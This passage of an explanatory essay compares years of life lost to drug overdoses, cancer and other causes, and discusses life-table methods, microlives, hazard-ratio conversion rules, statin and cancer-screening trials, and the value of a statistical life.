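| 35–44 | 20,116 | 44.2 | 20.6% |
| 45–54 | 16,735 | 41.0 | 10.6% |
| 55–64 | 16,087 | 38.6 | 4.5% |
| 65 and over | 8,195 | 13.4 | 0.3% |

The overdose death rate is only slightly lower at ages 55–64 than at 35–44, so a 60-year-old and a 40-year-old have nearly the same average risk of a fatal overdose. The 40-year-old, however, would lose about 17 more years of life. Overdoses make up a much smaller share of deaths in the older group because deaths from all other causes are about five times as common.

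### Years lost to opioid overdoses

The most detailed recent calculation for the United States is Hébert and Hill's *Impact of opioid overdoses on US life expectancy* (2024). They counted 81,806 death certificates from 2022 that listed drug poisoning as the underlying cause and named an opioid among the drugs. The median age at death was 40 for men and 41 for women.

To calculate how many years each person had lost, Hébert and Hill built a cause-eliminated life table without opioid overdoses. For each age group, they multiplied the number of opioid deaths by the remaining life expectancy in this table, averaged between the start of that group and the start of the next, and then added up the results. The total for 2022 was 3.1 million years, or 37.7 per death.

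They also compared life expectancy at birth with and without opioid deaths, and found a difference of 0.67 years. This is consistent with a loss of about 38 years per death if, at 2022 death rates, roughly 1.8 percent of newborns, or 1 in 56, would eventually die of an opioid overdose and the other 55 would lose nothing.

The loss varied widely between groups, at 1.5 years for American Indian and Alaska Native men, 1.1 years for Black men and 0.13 years for Asian women. West Virginia had the largest loss of any state, 1.7 years. These differences come mainly from how many people died. Nationally, the number of deaths rose by 64 percent between 2019 and 2022, while the years lost per death fell only slightly, from 39.2 to 37.7.

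Opioid deaths have since fallen by a third, to 54,045 in 2024 by Garnett and Miniño's count, so the figures of 3.1 million years and 0.67 years describe the epidemic near its peak. The table above allows a rough update that includes all drugs. If each overdose death in a ten-year age group is assumed to occur at the group's midpoint, and each one over 65 at age 70, the ordinary US life table for 2024 gives an average loss of about 35.5 years per death, or 2.8 million years in total. The same calculation with the 2023 deaths gives 36.5 years per death. Overdose death rates fell most among the young, by 37 percent at ages 15 to 24 compared with 9 percent above 65, so the years lost fell slightly faster than the number of deaths.

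### Cancer's lead in years

Comparing overdose with cancer requires an estimate of the years lost per cancer death. A rough estimate is 12 years, about the remaining life expectancy of a 76-year-old in the 2024 table. At that rate, the cancer deaths of 2024 account for 7.4 million years of life lost. The overdose deaths, at Hébert and Hill's 37.7 years each, account for 3.0 million, so cancer's total is 2.5 times as large.

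Hébert and Hill cite a higher estimate for cancer from the National Cancer Institute, 15 years lost per death. This raises the total for cancer to 9.3 million years and its lead to 3.1 to 1. They also cite 14 years for a stroke death and 9 for a COVID-19 death.

These figures come from slightly different methods. The National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2016* calculates years lost from ordinary US life tables, whereas Hébert and Hill's table excludes opioid deaths, which adds well under a year to each loss. Using ordinary life tables for both causes is fairer. Each cancer death then loses 15 years and each overdose death 35.5, so cancer's lead in total years lost is 3.3 to 1. A small mismatch remains because the life tables are about a decade apart. If losses per death stayed the same, the fall in overdoses would have widened the lead to nearly 3.8 to 1 by 2025.

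The 12-year figure is probably too low, because an average over all cancer deaths includes some at young ages, which add many years each. The Institute's chart for 2016 shows one type of cancer with an average loss of 71.9 years, which corresponds to death at about age seven.

Whichever figure is right, cancer accounts for more years of life lost in total. At the 2024 death counts, overdoses would account for more only if cancer shortened the lives of those it killed by less than about 4.5 years on average. But the average overdose death involves far more lost years than the average cancer death. A government deciding which cause does more damage overall needs the total, while someone deciding which single death to prevent needs the years lost per death.

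Accidents come closer to cancer. In the Institute's figures for 2016, they accounted for about 4.8 million years of life lost. The magazine Cancer Health reports 599,099 cancer deaths for 2017. At 15 years lost per death, that makes about 9 million years, slightly less than twice the total for accidents. Cancer caused about three times as many deaths as accidents in 2024. The average for accidents combines very different victims, since poisonings and falls are the two most common kinds, and falls mostly kill old people. A programme to prevent falls could therefore save as many lives as one to prevent overdoses, but far fewer years of life.

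Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can also reverse a ranking of totals if the numbers of deaths are close. *Assessing years of life lost versus number of deaths* (Taksler and Rothberg, 2017) assigned each person who died in the United States between 1995 and 2015 the remaining life expectancy for their age, sex and race. In 2015 heart disease caused the most deaths, but cancer caused the loss of 23 percent more years of life than heart disease did.

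Since cancer caused fewer deaths than heart disease, the average cancer death must have resulted in over 23 percent more years of life lost. If that was still true in 2024, when heart disease killed about 10 percent more people than cancer, cancer would still have led in life-years lost by at least 11 percent.

### The choice of yardstick

All these totals use the remaining life expectancy of the actual population. Many health departments instead count the years between each death and a fixed age, usually 75, and ignore deaths after it. They call the result years of potential life lost. A death at 20 then counts as 55 years lost, a death at 70 as 5, and a death at 80 as none. Using the US life table for 2024, the same deaths count as 59.7, 16.0 and 9.4 years lost. A death at 20 therefore counts 11 times as much as a death at 70 under the cut-off, but less than 4 times as much under the life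 table.

Ranking by years of life lost moves causes that kill young people up the list. The Oregon Public Health Division's *Premature death* reports that injuries, including suicides and homicides, caused 8.5 percent of deaths in the state in 2017. They ranked third by deaths and first by years lost before 75. In the National Cancer Institute's national figures for 2016, which measure years lost by remaining life expectancy, accidents ranked behind cancer and heart disease. The rankings differ partly because the Institute counted suicides and homicides separately.

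A cut-off also widens cancer's lead over heart disease. According to *A Comprehensive 16-Year Analysis of National Center for Health Statistics Data*, cancer accounted for 1,451.6 years of life lost before age 75 per 100,000 people between 2000 and 2016, and heart disease for 1,055.4. That is a lead of 38 percent, compared with Taksler and Rothberg's 23 percent for 2015 alone. Cancer's lead has not always been this large, because early deaths from heart disease used to be much more common. In CDC's *Years of potential life lost before age 75*, the age-adjusted rate for heart disease falls from 2,238.7 years per 100,000 people in 1980 to 958.9 in 2016.

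Overdoses made up 2.6 percent of all US deaths in 2024, but about 6 percent of the years lost when measured by remaining life expectancy, using the same midpoints as before. When measured by years lost before 75, their share was about 10 percent. Cancer's share by that measure was 21 percent in the 2000–2016 data, about twice that of overdose, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ.

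The measure with a cut-off age is easy to calculate and explain, and it suits a health department that aims to reduce deaths before old age. But preventing a death at 76 does not count, even if the person would have lived to 90, so the measure is a poor guide to treatments for diseases of old age.

Using remaining life expectancy avoids an abrupt age cutoff, but it requires choosing whose life expectancy to use. At 65, American women can expect 20.8 more years and American men 18.4, according to Xu and colleagues. With separate tables for each sex, a man's death at 65 therefore counts for 2.4 years less than a woman's. Separate tables by race, which Taksler and Rothberg also used, have a more troubling effect. A death counts for less in a group with high mortality at every age, because people in that group have fewer expected years left. This may accurately forecast how long they would have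 lived, but using it to measure how much a death matters penalizes groups for being disadvantaged.

An ideal life table avoids the problem by assigning the same loss to everyone who dies at the same age, based on very low mortality rates that people might one day achieve. The Global Burden of Disease study uses one. *The burden of mental health-related mortality in the Baltic States in 2007-2018* measures deaths in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania against a World Health Organization standard life expectancy for 2050. Because all three countries share one standard, a rise in one country's life expectancy does not change the loss assigned to a death at a given age.

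An ideal table increases the years lost for every death, but by a larger percentage at older ages. Compared with the US table for 2024, the Global Burden of Disease table adds 16 percent to the years lost from a death at 20 and 38 percent to those from a death at 80. It would therefore raise cancer's lead over overdose from about 3.3 to 1 to roughly 3.5 to 1. It would also overstate the years of life that preventing these deaths could save today, since the people saved would face actual US death rates.

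Hébert and Hill use a table without opioid deaths, so they answer the narrower question of how long the victims would have lived if opioids had stopped killing anyone. The choice of table makes little difference for opioids, which take 0.67 years off life expectancy. It would matter more for cancer, because eliminating it would add years to everyone's life expectancy.

### Catalogues of risks

Death records also supplied some of the data for the first long lists of risks in units of time. Cohen and Lee calculated losses over a whole lifetime and within particular age ranges. Besides diseases and accidents, they covered occupations, marital status, geography, saccharin, the contraceptive pill and service in the US armed forces in Vietnam. They also compared the risks of radiation from the nuclear industry with those of similar or competing activities. Cohen published an extended and updated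 version in 1991.

Such a catalogue is appealing because it puts very different dangers on one scale. It could list opioid overdose at 245 days, using Hébert and Hill's result for 2022 death rates, or at about 620 days for West Virginia. It could list cancer at 827 days, converted from Keyfitz's 2.265 years. Each figure assumes a whole lifetime lived under the death rates of a single year.

However, entries in the same list can be averages over different groups. An entry for a cause of death, such as accidents or cancer, is normally an average over the whole population, while an entry for a habit, such as smoking, is an average over the people who have it. If smokers lose several years each and a fifth of the population smokes, the loss averaged over everyone is only a fifth as large. A reader who compares the entries for accidents and smoking is therefore comparing harm across the whole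 population with harm to the average smoker.

Entries for marital status or geography may also reflect more than the effect of marriage or location. Unmarried people may die earlier partly because illness makes people less likely to marry, in which case marrying would not recover all the lost days. A cause-eliminated life table at least starts from deaths that a doctor or coroner attributed to the cause.

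### The average resident and the person at risk

The difference between the population average and personal risk is especially large for overdose. In 2022, opioids killed about 25 of every 100,000 US residents, and each death meant an average loss of 37.7 years of life. That year's risk therefore reduced the average resident's life expectancy by about three and a half days. Hardly anyone faced that average risk, because heavy users lost far more and most people who did not use opioids lost almost nothing.

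Hébert and Hill cite a study of people with opioid use disorder, in which about 8 of every 1,000 died of an overdose each year between 2006 and 2014. Multiplying 0.008 by 37.7 years gives a loss of 0.30 years, or 110 days, for each year of exposure. In the units of the first section, the risk is 8,000 micromorts a year, or 22 a day, and each day of exposure shortens life expectancy by about seven hours. Exposure from age 30 to 40 shortens it by about three and a half years, even if the person stops at 40 and then faces only ordinary death rates.

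National figures give a similar rate. An estimated 7 million Americans had opioid use disorder in 2019, when 49,860 people died of opioid overdoses. If everyone who died had the disorder, the rate was 7.1 per 1,000. If the number of people with the disorder stayed at 7 million, the rate rose to 11.7 per 1,000 in 2022, when a year with the disorder would have shortened life by an average of about 160 days, and fell to 7.7 per 1,000 by 2024. These rates are rough because some of those who died did not have the disorder and the number of people with it may have changed.

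Local averages are misleading in the same way. Jennings calculated 173 overdose deaths per 100,000 residents in Rio Arriba County, New Mexico, the highest rate in his analysis. At 35.5 years lost per death, the average resident lost about 22 days of life in a year, compared with 3 days for the average American in 2024. Someone who moved to the county would not lose 22 days unless the move also changed their drug use.

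The population average is still the right number for some decisions. A government that wants to know how many years it could save by eliminating overdoses has to include everyone, and the total is the same whether it divides the loss among 330 million residents or 7 million people with the disorder. But the average of three days is irrelevant to a person deciding whether to start using opioids.

### Errors on death certificates

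The comparisons above also depend on how doctors, medical examiners and coroners record causes of death. Hébert and Hill note that the United States has guidelines for this but no standardized process, and they think the records likely miss some opioid overdoses. They report no margins of error because the death counts cover the whole population instead of a sample. They think the largest source of error is probably misclassified causes of death, which is hard to quantify.

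The share of overdose death certificates that named the drugs involved rose from 81 percent in 2014 to 96 percent in 2024, so some of the apparent rise in deaths from particular drugs over that period must reflect better recording. Better recording affects the total for all overdoses less, because that total does not depend on identifying the drug. If all the unspecified overdoses in 2024 had involved an opioid, the opioid count would have been about 6 percent higher.

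Errors in recording race are larger. Garnett and Miniño found that American Indian and Alaska Native people had the highest overdose death rate in 2024, at 51.6 per 100,000. Death certificates often list them as another race, so the group's true death rate is about 34 percent higher than the official rate. Nobody has measured the error for overdoses separately. If it is the same as for other causes, the true overdose death rate was nearly 70 per 100,000.

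None of this changes the national ranking. If the true number of overdose deaths in 2024 were 10 percent higher than the official one, cancer would still account for 3.0 times as many years of life lost as overdoses, down from 3.3 times.

### How long would the people saved live?

All the calculations so far assume that people saved from an overdose would live as long as others their age. This assumption is a more serious source of uncertainty. The study that Hébert and Hill cite found that people with opioid use disorder had 10 times the mortality of the general population. Overdoses were only part of the reason, as the disorder is also associated with high death rates from other major causes, including HIV and hepatitis C infections.

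At 2025 US death rates, an average 40-year-old has 41 years left. If their mortality were five times the normal rate for the rest of their life, they would have about 24 years left, and at ten times the normal rate, about 18. Eighteen years is not much more than the 15 that the National Cancer Institute assigns to the average cancer death, so on this most pessimistic assumption, cancer's lead in years lost would be nearly as large as its lead in deaths.

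The assumption is too pessimistic for several reasons. The tenfold figure includes overdose deaths, so it overstates the danger that remains once a programme has prevented them. People can also recover, and their mortality may then fall towards normal. A consistent comparison would also adjust the cancer figure, since many people who die of cancer smoked and would have been at higher risk of heart and lung disease. Mackenbach and colleagues' Dutch data suggest that the adjustment for cancer would be smaller than for other diseases, but their study did not cover overdoses.

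The years of life gained by preventing a death depend on how it is prevented. Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, can save someone's life without changing their drug use. If a 40-year-old continues to have an overdose risk of 8 per 1,000 each year but is otherwise as healthy as average, they have about 34 years left instead of 41, so the risk of another overdose reduces the gain by only about a sixth. Most of the possible reduction comes from other illnesses that accompany addiction.

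Treating the addiction itself could reduce both dangers. Effective medications exist, but Hébert and Hill cite an estimate that only 28 percent of people who need treatment receive it. Treatment might also prevent deaths that the certificates attribute to infections and other causes, which the 3.1 million years don't include. That total can therefore exceed the years of life that reversing overdoses would save and still be less than the years lost to opioid addiction.

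## Cohort studies and trials: from hazard ratios to time lost

Death certificates record causes such as cancers and overdoses, but not habits such as eating red meat or not exercising. To estimate the effects of habits, researchers use cohort studies, in which they record how a large group of people live, follow them for years, and compare the death rates of those with and without a habit. They usually publish the result as a hazard ratio, which is easy to misread. After one study found a hazard ratio of 1.13 for eating an extra 85-gram portion of red meat a day, the Daily Express reported that eating less red meat could prevent 10 percent of all deaths. Spiegelhalter (2012), in *Using speed of ageing and “microlives”*, proposed converting such ratios into minutes of life per day.

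### Red meat and cigarettes in half-hours

At the death rates of the time, an average Englishman of 35 could expect to live another 45 years, to the age of 80. Spiegelhalter applied the ratio of 1.13 to the mortality rate at every age from 35 onwards and recalculated the life table. Life expectancy fell by about a year, to 79. A loss of one year over 45 years is about eight days per year, or half an hour per day, which is one microlife. Averaged over many people with a lifelong habit, each daily burger is associated with a loss of about 30 minutes of life.

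For a man who smokes 15 to 24 cigarettes a day, the hazard ratio is 2.17 and the loss is 7.7 years. Dividing this loss by 45 years would give about 8 microlives a day. Spiegelhalter's figure is 10, which comes from dividing by the 37 years the smoker has left, and equals about 15 minutes of life lost per cigarette. Spiegelhalter compares this to rushing towards death at 29 hours a day instead of 24.

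His figures for men aged 35 include the following:

| Daily habit | Hazard ratio | Change in life expectancy (years) | Microlives per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking 15–24 cigarettes | 2.17 | −7.7 | −10 |
| Every 5 points of body mass index above 22.5 | 1.29 | −2.5 | −3 |
| One portion of red meat | 1.13 | −1.2 | −1 |
| Two hours of television | 1.08 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Taking a statin | 0.91 | +1.0 | +1 |
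| First 20 minutes of moderate exercise | 0.81 | +2.2 | +2 |
| Five servings of fruit and vegetables | 0.66 | +4.3 | +4 |

The microlives are rounded, so red meat and television look equally harmful, although the loss from red meat is about 70 percent larger.

For hazard ratios between 0.75 and 1.3, Spiegelhalter found a daily loss of about 10.9 × ln(hazard ratio) microlives for men and 9.3 × ln(hazard ratio) for women. Each 10 percent increase in the mortality rate therefore means a loss of about one microlife a day. Counting from age 25 instead of 35 lowers these multipliers by about 20 percent, and counting from 45 raises them by about 20 percent.

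The logarithm is also why microlives from different habits can be added. If two habits act independently, their hazard ratios multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Spiegelhalter cites a British cohort study of smoking, drinking, inactivity and poor diet. Multiplying the four separate ratios gave 3.99, close to the ratio of 4.04 for people with all four habits.

A microlife is an average over a lifetime of exposure, so the 15 minutes per cigarette are not the effect of a single cigarette or of smoking at a particular age.

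### A conversion rule in years

Dynomight gives a similar rule for US males:

gain in life expectancy ≈ ln(1 ÷ hazard ratio) × 12.93 years.

As before, 12.93 years is the average loss per death. The logarithm makes the rule more accurate for large changes. For example, as the hazard ratio approaches zero, the predicted gain grows without limit, as it should if nobody dies. A ratio of 0.75 corresponds to a gain of about 3.7 years, and a ratio of 1.25 to a loss of about 2.9 years.

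Spiegelhalter's shortcut is nearly the same rule in different units. For men, 10.9 half-hours are 22.7 percent of a day, and 22.7 percent of 45 years is 10.2 years, which replaces dynomight's 12.93. His number is lower partly because he starts at 35 and leaves out deaths before that age, which take away the most years of life. For red meat, his rule gives a loss of 1.2 years, and dynomight's gives 1.6.

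Both rules assume that the hazard ratio is the same at every age. An older formula, from *The Standardized Mortality Ratio and Life Expectancy* (Tsai, Hardy and Wen, 1992), makes the same assumption and starts from the ratio of a group's deaths to the number expected at the general population's death rates. Real hazard ratios vary with age. Being slightly overweight, for instance, is associated with higher mortality among the young but lower mortality among the old. Studies still publish a single ratio because they rarely have enough deaths to estimate one for each age.

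Dynomight argues that a single hazard ratio is usually good enough. Cox regression, the standard method of estimating that ratio, in effect averages the ratios at different ages, weighting each by the number of deaths at that age. To predict life expectancy, the right weights would be the number of deaths times the remaining life expectancy. These weights emphasize ages 20 to 50 more and ages 80 to 95 less. But both sets of weights are concentrated between 50 and 90, so the two averages seldom differ much.

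Dynomight tested the rule in a simulation that used actual US male death rates. The rule was very accurate when the hazard ratio was constant, and also when it varied randomly from one year of age to the next, because the variations cancelled out. Errors were larger when the ratio changed systematically with age. The rule overestimates the gain in life expectancy if a treatment works better in older people and underestimates it if the treatment works better in younger people. Dynomight found it difficult to produce an error of more than about 30 percent as long as the ratio changed gradually and stayed on the same side of 1.

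The rule fails badly in more extreme cases. It greatly overestimates the gain from a treatment that works very well between 85 and 95 but does nothing at other ages, because many deaths occur at those ages but few years are left to gain. If a treatment harms the young and helps the old, the rule can even show a gain when the average life gets shorter. As an approximation, dynomight weights ages 20 to 50 at 27 percent of life expectancy and ages 50 to 90 at 73 percent. A drug that raised mortality by 30 percent in the younger group and lowered it by 10 percent in the older one would thus slightly shorten the average life. But far more people die after 50 than before, so a study of all ages would probably find a hazard ratio below 1.

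Participants' ages matter for the same reason. A study that enrols only people over 50 still covers most deaths, but one that enrols only people over 70, or only people under 50, may miss ages at which the ratio is different.

### Thirty health risks in Taiwan

With a large enough cohort, researchers can skip the conversion and build separate life tables for people with and without a risk. Tsai, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Converting health risks into loss of life years*, did this for 543,410 adults who joined a private health screening programme in Taiwan between 1994 and 2008. Over an average follow-up of 8.1 years, 18,747 of them died. For each of 30 risks, the researchers calculated how much shorter life expectancy at age 30 was for people with the risk than for a reference group without it. They also estimated a hazard ratio for each risk by Cox regression.

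The table shows some of the results for men, with ranks out of 30. The last column is what dynomight's rule would predict from the hazard ratio.

| Risk | Hazard ratio | Rank by ratio | Years lost | Rank by years | Years lost by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate of 90 or more | 2.16 | 1 | 9.9 | 1 | 10.0 |
| Protein in the urine | 2.11 | 2 | 9.1 | 2 | 9.7 |
| Diabetes | 2.02 | 3 | 8.9 | 3 | 9.1 |
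| Current smoking | 1.69 | 8 | 5.7 | 11 | 6.8 |
| Mild anaemia | 1.56 | 11 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Hepatitis B infection | 1.55 | 12 (tied) | 4.4 | 15 | 5.7 |
| Obesity | 1.53 | 15 | 3.8 | 19 | 5.5 |
| High systolic blood pressure | 1.48 | 16 (tied) | 4.4 | 16 | 5.1 |
| High cholesterol | 1.13 | 29 | 0.9 | 29 | 1.6 |

The two rankings agree at the top and bottom but differ in between. Mild anaemia and hepatitis B have almost the same hazard ratio, but men with anaemia lost about three more years of life than men with hepatitis B. One possible reason is that the two ratios vary differently with age. Another is that Tsai and colleagues adjusted the hazard ratios, but not the years lost, for smoking, weight, blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol, although this changed most of the ratios little.

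Dynomight's rule gives good estimates of the time lost to the largest risks, even though it uses US death rates. For obesity and high cholesterol, it overestimates the time lost by much more than 30 percent.

Tsai and colleagues were surprised to find that the years lost to two risks together nearly equalled the sum of the years lost to each. Men with both diabetes and protein in the urine lost 16.2 years, while the separate losses add up to 18.0. Physical inactivity and high blood pressure together shortened life by 9.2 years, almost exactly the sum of their separate losses. The logarithmic rule predicts this pattern for risks that act independently.

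Tsai and colleagues suggest that two-thirds of the cohort could in theory gain up to 16 years of life by substantially reducing two of their risks. That would be true only if the risks caused the whole difference in lifespan. A fast resting pulse is often a sign of poor fitness or illness, and slowing it with a drug would not necessarily remove the underlying problem. Low cholesterol was associated with a loss of 4 to 5 years, and high cholesterol with a loss of only about 1. But some illnesses lower cholesterol, so raising it might not help.

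This problem is called confounding when some other factor affects both the risk and mortality. People who eat a lot of red meat may also smoke more or earn less, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Small hazard ratios are especially vulnerable to confounding. Suppose it has inflated the ratios for red meat and smoking by 8 percent each. Correcting for this would lower the red meat ratio from 1.13 to about 1.05 and remove nearly two-thirds of the apparent loss of life. It would lower the smoking ratio from 2.17 to about 2.0 and remove only a tenth of the loss.

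Even for smoking, the estimates vary widely. Tsai and colleagues found a loss of 5.7 years for men and 7.0 for women. In another Taiwanese cohort, *Impact of Healthy Lifestyle Factors on Life Expectancy* found a loss of only 2.31 years, but it grouped current and former smokers together, and people who quit can regain some of the loss. *Are passive smoking, air pollution and obesity a greater mortality risk* gives 10 years for male doctors who were lifelong smokers, averaging 18 cigarettes a day from age 18. A figure for the average smoker can therefore be much lower than the loss for someone who never quits.

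### Statin trials and the gap between survival curves

Randomised trials avoid confounding because they assign treatment at random. They can also directly measure the time gained. Researchers plot the share of each group still alive against time, and the area between the two curves is the average time gained during the trial. *Postponement of Death by Statin Use* (Hansen, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of measure the average postponement of the outcome.

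Statins, which lower cholesterol, seem to do very little by this measure. Eleven placebo-controlled trials with published survival curves for death from any cause lasted 2.0 to 6.1 years. In the six primary prevention trials, which enrolled people without known cardiovascular disease, the gain in survival time ranged from −5 to 19 days, with a median of 3.2 days. In the five secondary prevention trials, which enrolled patients who already had the disease, it ranged from −10 to 27 days, with a median of 4.1 days.

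Spiegelhalter estimates that men gain about one year from a statin, about a hundred times as much. The two results are compatible because a trial measures only the time gained before it ends. Suppose 1 percent of untreated patients die each year and the hazard ratio is 0.91, the value Spiegelhalter used. After one year, the share of patients still alive is 0.09 percentage points higher in the treated group, and after five years it is about 0.45 points higher. The gap averages about 0.225 points over the five years, so the average treated patient gains 0.011 years, or four days.

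For a short trial with mortality rate m, hazard ratio r and length T, the gain is approximately

½ × (1 − r) × m × T².

Doubling the length of the trial therefore roughly quadruples the gain. Most of the benefit comes after the trial ends. If the extra 0.45 percent of patients who are alive after five years live another 20 years on average, they add another 33 days to the average gain, even if everybody stops taking the drug when the trial ends. Taking the drug for decades, through the ages when most deaths occur, could plausibly add a year.

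But that longer estimate assumes that the benefit seen in the trial is real and that the patients saved do not soon die of something else. *Long-Term Effects of Statin Treatment in Elderly People* describes a trial in which these assumptions seem to have failed. Older people at high risk received the statin pravastatin or a placebo for an average of 3.2 years, and researchers tracked deaths to an average of 8.6 years. By then 42 percent of the participants had died. Coronary mortality was 20 percent lower in the statin group, but deaths from stroke and other cardiovascular diseases tended to be higher, and overall mortality was no lower. Multiplying the coronary deaths prevented by a normal remaining life expectancy would have predicted a gain that did not appear in the trial.

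### Cancer screening trials

Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests*, tried to estimate the time gained from six common cancer screening tests. They combined 18 randomised trials with 2.1 million participants in total and, in most cases, 10 to 15 years of follow-up. They compared deaths from all causes so that the result would include deaths caused by screening itself, such as from a perforated bowel or surgical complications.

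Only sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel with a camera, showed a statistically significant gain. Bretthauer and colleagues concluded that current evidence does not support the claim that common screening tests, except possibly sigmoidoscopy, extend life.

The figures in days are less reliable than this conclusion, because Bretthauer and colleagues calculated them by multiplying the follow-up time by one minus the relative risk of death. For sigmoidoscopy, the relative risk was 0.98 over 15 years, and 2 percent of 15 years is 110 days. This method treats a 2 percent fall in deaths as a 2 percent increase in time lived. But about 85 percent of the participants survived all 15 years, so screening could not have given them any more time within that period.

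The gap between the survival curves gives a better estimate. By the end of the sigmoidoscopy trials, 14.3 percent of the screened group and 14.6 percent of the unscreened group had died. If the gap grew steadily, the average gain within the trials was only about 8 days. The last column below shows the result for each test, using the approximate formula from the statin example.

| Test | Follow-up (years) | Relative risk of death | Published gain in days (95% confidence interval) | Gain within the trial by the area formula (days) |
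|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidoscopy | 15 | 0.98 | 110 (0 to 274) | 8 |
| CT scan for lung cancer in smokers and former smokers | 10 | 0.97 | 107 (−286 to 430) | 7 |
| Colonoscopy | 10 | 0.99 | 37 (−146 to 146) | 2 |
| PSA blood test for prostate cancer | 10 | 0.99 | 37 (−37 to 73) | 2 |
| Mammography | 13 | 1.00 | 0 (−190 to 237) | 0 |
| Stool test every two years | 15 | 1.00 | 0 (−55 to 55) | 0 |

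Rounding makes some of these numbers even less certain. The colonoscopy figures come from a single trial, in which 11.03 percent of the screening group and 11.04 percent of the other group died within ten years, according to *What is confirmed in colorectal cancer screening?*. The relative risk was therefore about 0.999, and using that value instead of 0.99 in the published method would give a gain of 3 days instead of 37. *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a later analysis of 17 screening trials, also identified eight issues in the data that Bretthauer and colleagues had presented.

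The published figures overestimate the time gained within the trials but leave out time gained afterwards, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Bretthauer and colleagues cite modelling studies that estimated gains of 15 days from sigmoidoscopy, 32 days from breast cancer screening and 71 days from lung cancer screening. Those estimates depend on the assumption that preventing cancer deaths reduces deaths overall, which the trials were too small to confirm.

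Stracci, Martinelli and colleagues (2024), in *About cancer screenings and saving lives*, explain why. A single cancer causes a small share of all deaths, so even an effective test can hardly change the total. They cite a calculation that a 20 percent cut in breast cancer deaths would reduce overall mortality by at most 1.8 percent, and that a trial would need about half a million people to detect a reduction of 2 to 3 percent. In the colonoscopy trial, colorectal cancer caused only 2.6 percent of deaths in the unscreened group. The confidence interval for overall mortality ran from a 4 percent decrease to a 4 percent increase, so the trial could not have detected a change in overall mortality even if screening had prevented every colorectal cancer death.

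Stracci and colleagues also think the follow-up was too short. A US trial that screened the same people for several cancers found no reduction in overall mortality after 11 years but a small, significant one after 17. HealthDay's *Sigmoidoscopy screening can reduce colorectal cancer incidence death* (2026) reports that in a Norwegian trial, one offer of sigmoidoscopy still reduced the number of colorectal cancers after 23 years, and reduced deaths from the disease among men.

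Many people in the trials also did not follow their group's assignment. Only about 40 percent of those invited for screening in the colonoscopy trial attended, and 47 percent of the group not offered screening in the US sigmoidoscopy trial had a bowel examination anyway. The trials therefore measured the effect of offering a test. If 40 percent attend and those who stay away gain nothing, the average gain per attendee is two and a half times the gain per person invited.

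Stracci and colleagues object to average lifetime gained because it suggests that everyone screened benefits. In the sigmoidoscopy trials, colorectal cancer killed 661 people in the screened group and 827 in an unscreened group of almost the same size, a difference of about 1 person in 830. If each person whose death was prevented gained 15 years, the average gain across everyone screened would be about a week, although most of them would gain nothing. The average is still useful for comparing screening with other ways of spending money or time. People deciding whether to have the test would learn more from the 1 in 830 and the 15 years shown separately, along with the risks of harm.

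### Whose years are lost?

The screening example assumes that a difference of 166 deaths means 166 people gained 15 years each, which a trial cannot confirm. In 1991, Robins and Greenland proved that researchers can determine the total years lost from data on exposed and unexposed groups, but not how those years are divided among the people who died. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (Morfeld, 2004) illustrates this result with imaginary pairs of identical twins in which one twin has been exposed to a hazard.

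Suppose that the exposed twins die at 70 and 75, and the unexposed twins at 75 and 80. Each exposed twin may have lost five years. Or the one who died at 70 may have lost ten years and the other none. The ages at death and the total loss of ten years are the same in both cases, but the hazard hastened two deaths in the first case and only one in the second. Real studies have no identical twins to show which case is true.

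The usual method multiplies the excess deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy of the unexposed. Here it assigns 7.5 years to the death at 70 and 2.5 years to the death at 75. The total is correct, but the split between the two deaths matches neither of the two possibilities. Morfeld found the same problem in a life table for 100,000 men. Two assumptions about how a hazard acted produced the same deaths and total of 255,094 lost years, but distributed those years differently across ages.

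Counting excess deaths does not solve the problem. Greenland and Robins distinguish cases that would not have occurred without an exposure from cases to which the exposure contributed. With death from any cause, the difference between the two counts becomes extreme if the study lasts long enough. By age 80, everybody in the twin example is dead, so there are no excess deaths, even if the hazard shortened both exposed lives.

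A well-designed study can therefore estimate how many years the average smoker loses to smoking. Estimating how many people smoking kills, or how many years each of them loses, requires further assumptions about how it kills. Even the average is accurate only if smokers and non-smokers are otherwise comparable. Morfeld's proof for the usual method also requires that the exposure never prolongs anyone's life.

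Years lost to a particular disease are even harder to estimate. Suppose that two men exposed to asbestos die of lung cancer at 60 and 70. Without asbestos, the first would have died of a heart attack at 65 and the second of lung cancer at 75, so asbestos shortened their lives by ten years in total. If the comparison group is their unexposed twins, the usual method gives 15 years when applied only to lung cancer. It counts ten lost years for the man who died at 60, because the twins lived ten years past that age on average, but it subtracts nothing for the heart attack at 65, which was not a lung cancer death. Morfeld raised this objection to an analysis of US uranium miners that estimated the years of life lost to lung cancer per year of work in the mines.

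## Economic evidence: is a life saved or a year gained what people value?

Two safety measures can save the same number of lives but very different numbers of years of life. Economists study whether lives or years matter more to people by looking at what people pay, or say they would pay, for a small cut in their own risk of death. The amount tends to rise until middle age and then level off or fall, which fits neither a fixed value per life nor a fixed value per year.

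### The value of a statistical life

Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, explain the basic measure with an example. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to accept a job in which the risk of a fatal accident is higher by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people take such jobs, on average one more of them dies each year, and together they receive an extra $5 million. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $5 million, or $500 divided by 0.0001. This equals $5 per micromort, a one-in-a-million risk of death. The VSL is a price for small risks, so it does not imply that any of these workers would accept $5 million to die.

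Some estimates come from behaviour, such as the wages people accept for dangerous work or the prices they pay for safety products. Others come from surveys that ask people what they would pay for a small cut in risk, typically between 1 and 1.5 in 10,000 in recent surveys. The OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL* brings together nearly 4,000 estimates from studies published since the 1970s. In 2022 dollars, the average is $7.1 million for surveys and $8.4 million for studies of wages and markets.

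These averages exclude extreme results. Including the most extreme 1.4 percent of recent survey estimates would raise their average from $7.3 million to $60 million. The median of all the estimates, $5.0 million, is less sensitive to extreme results.

### Converting lives into years

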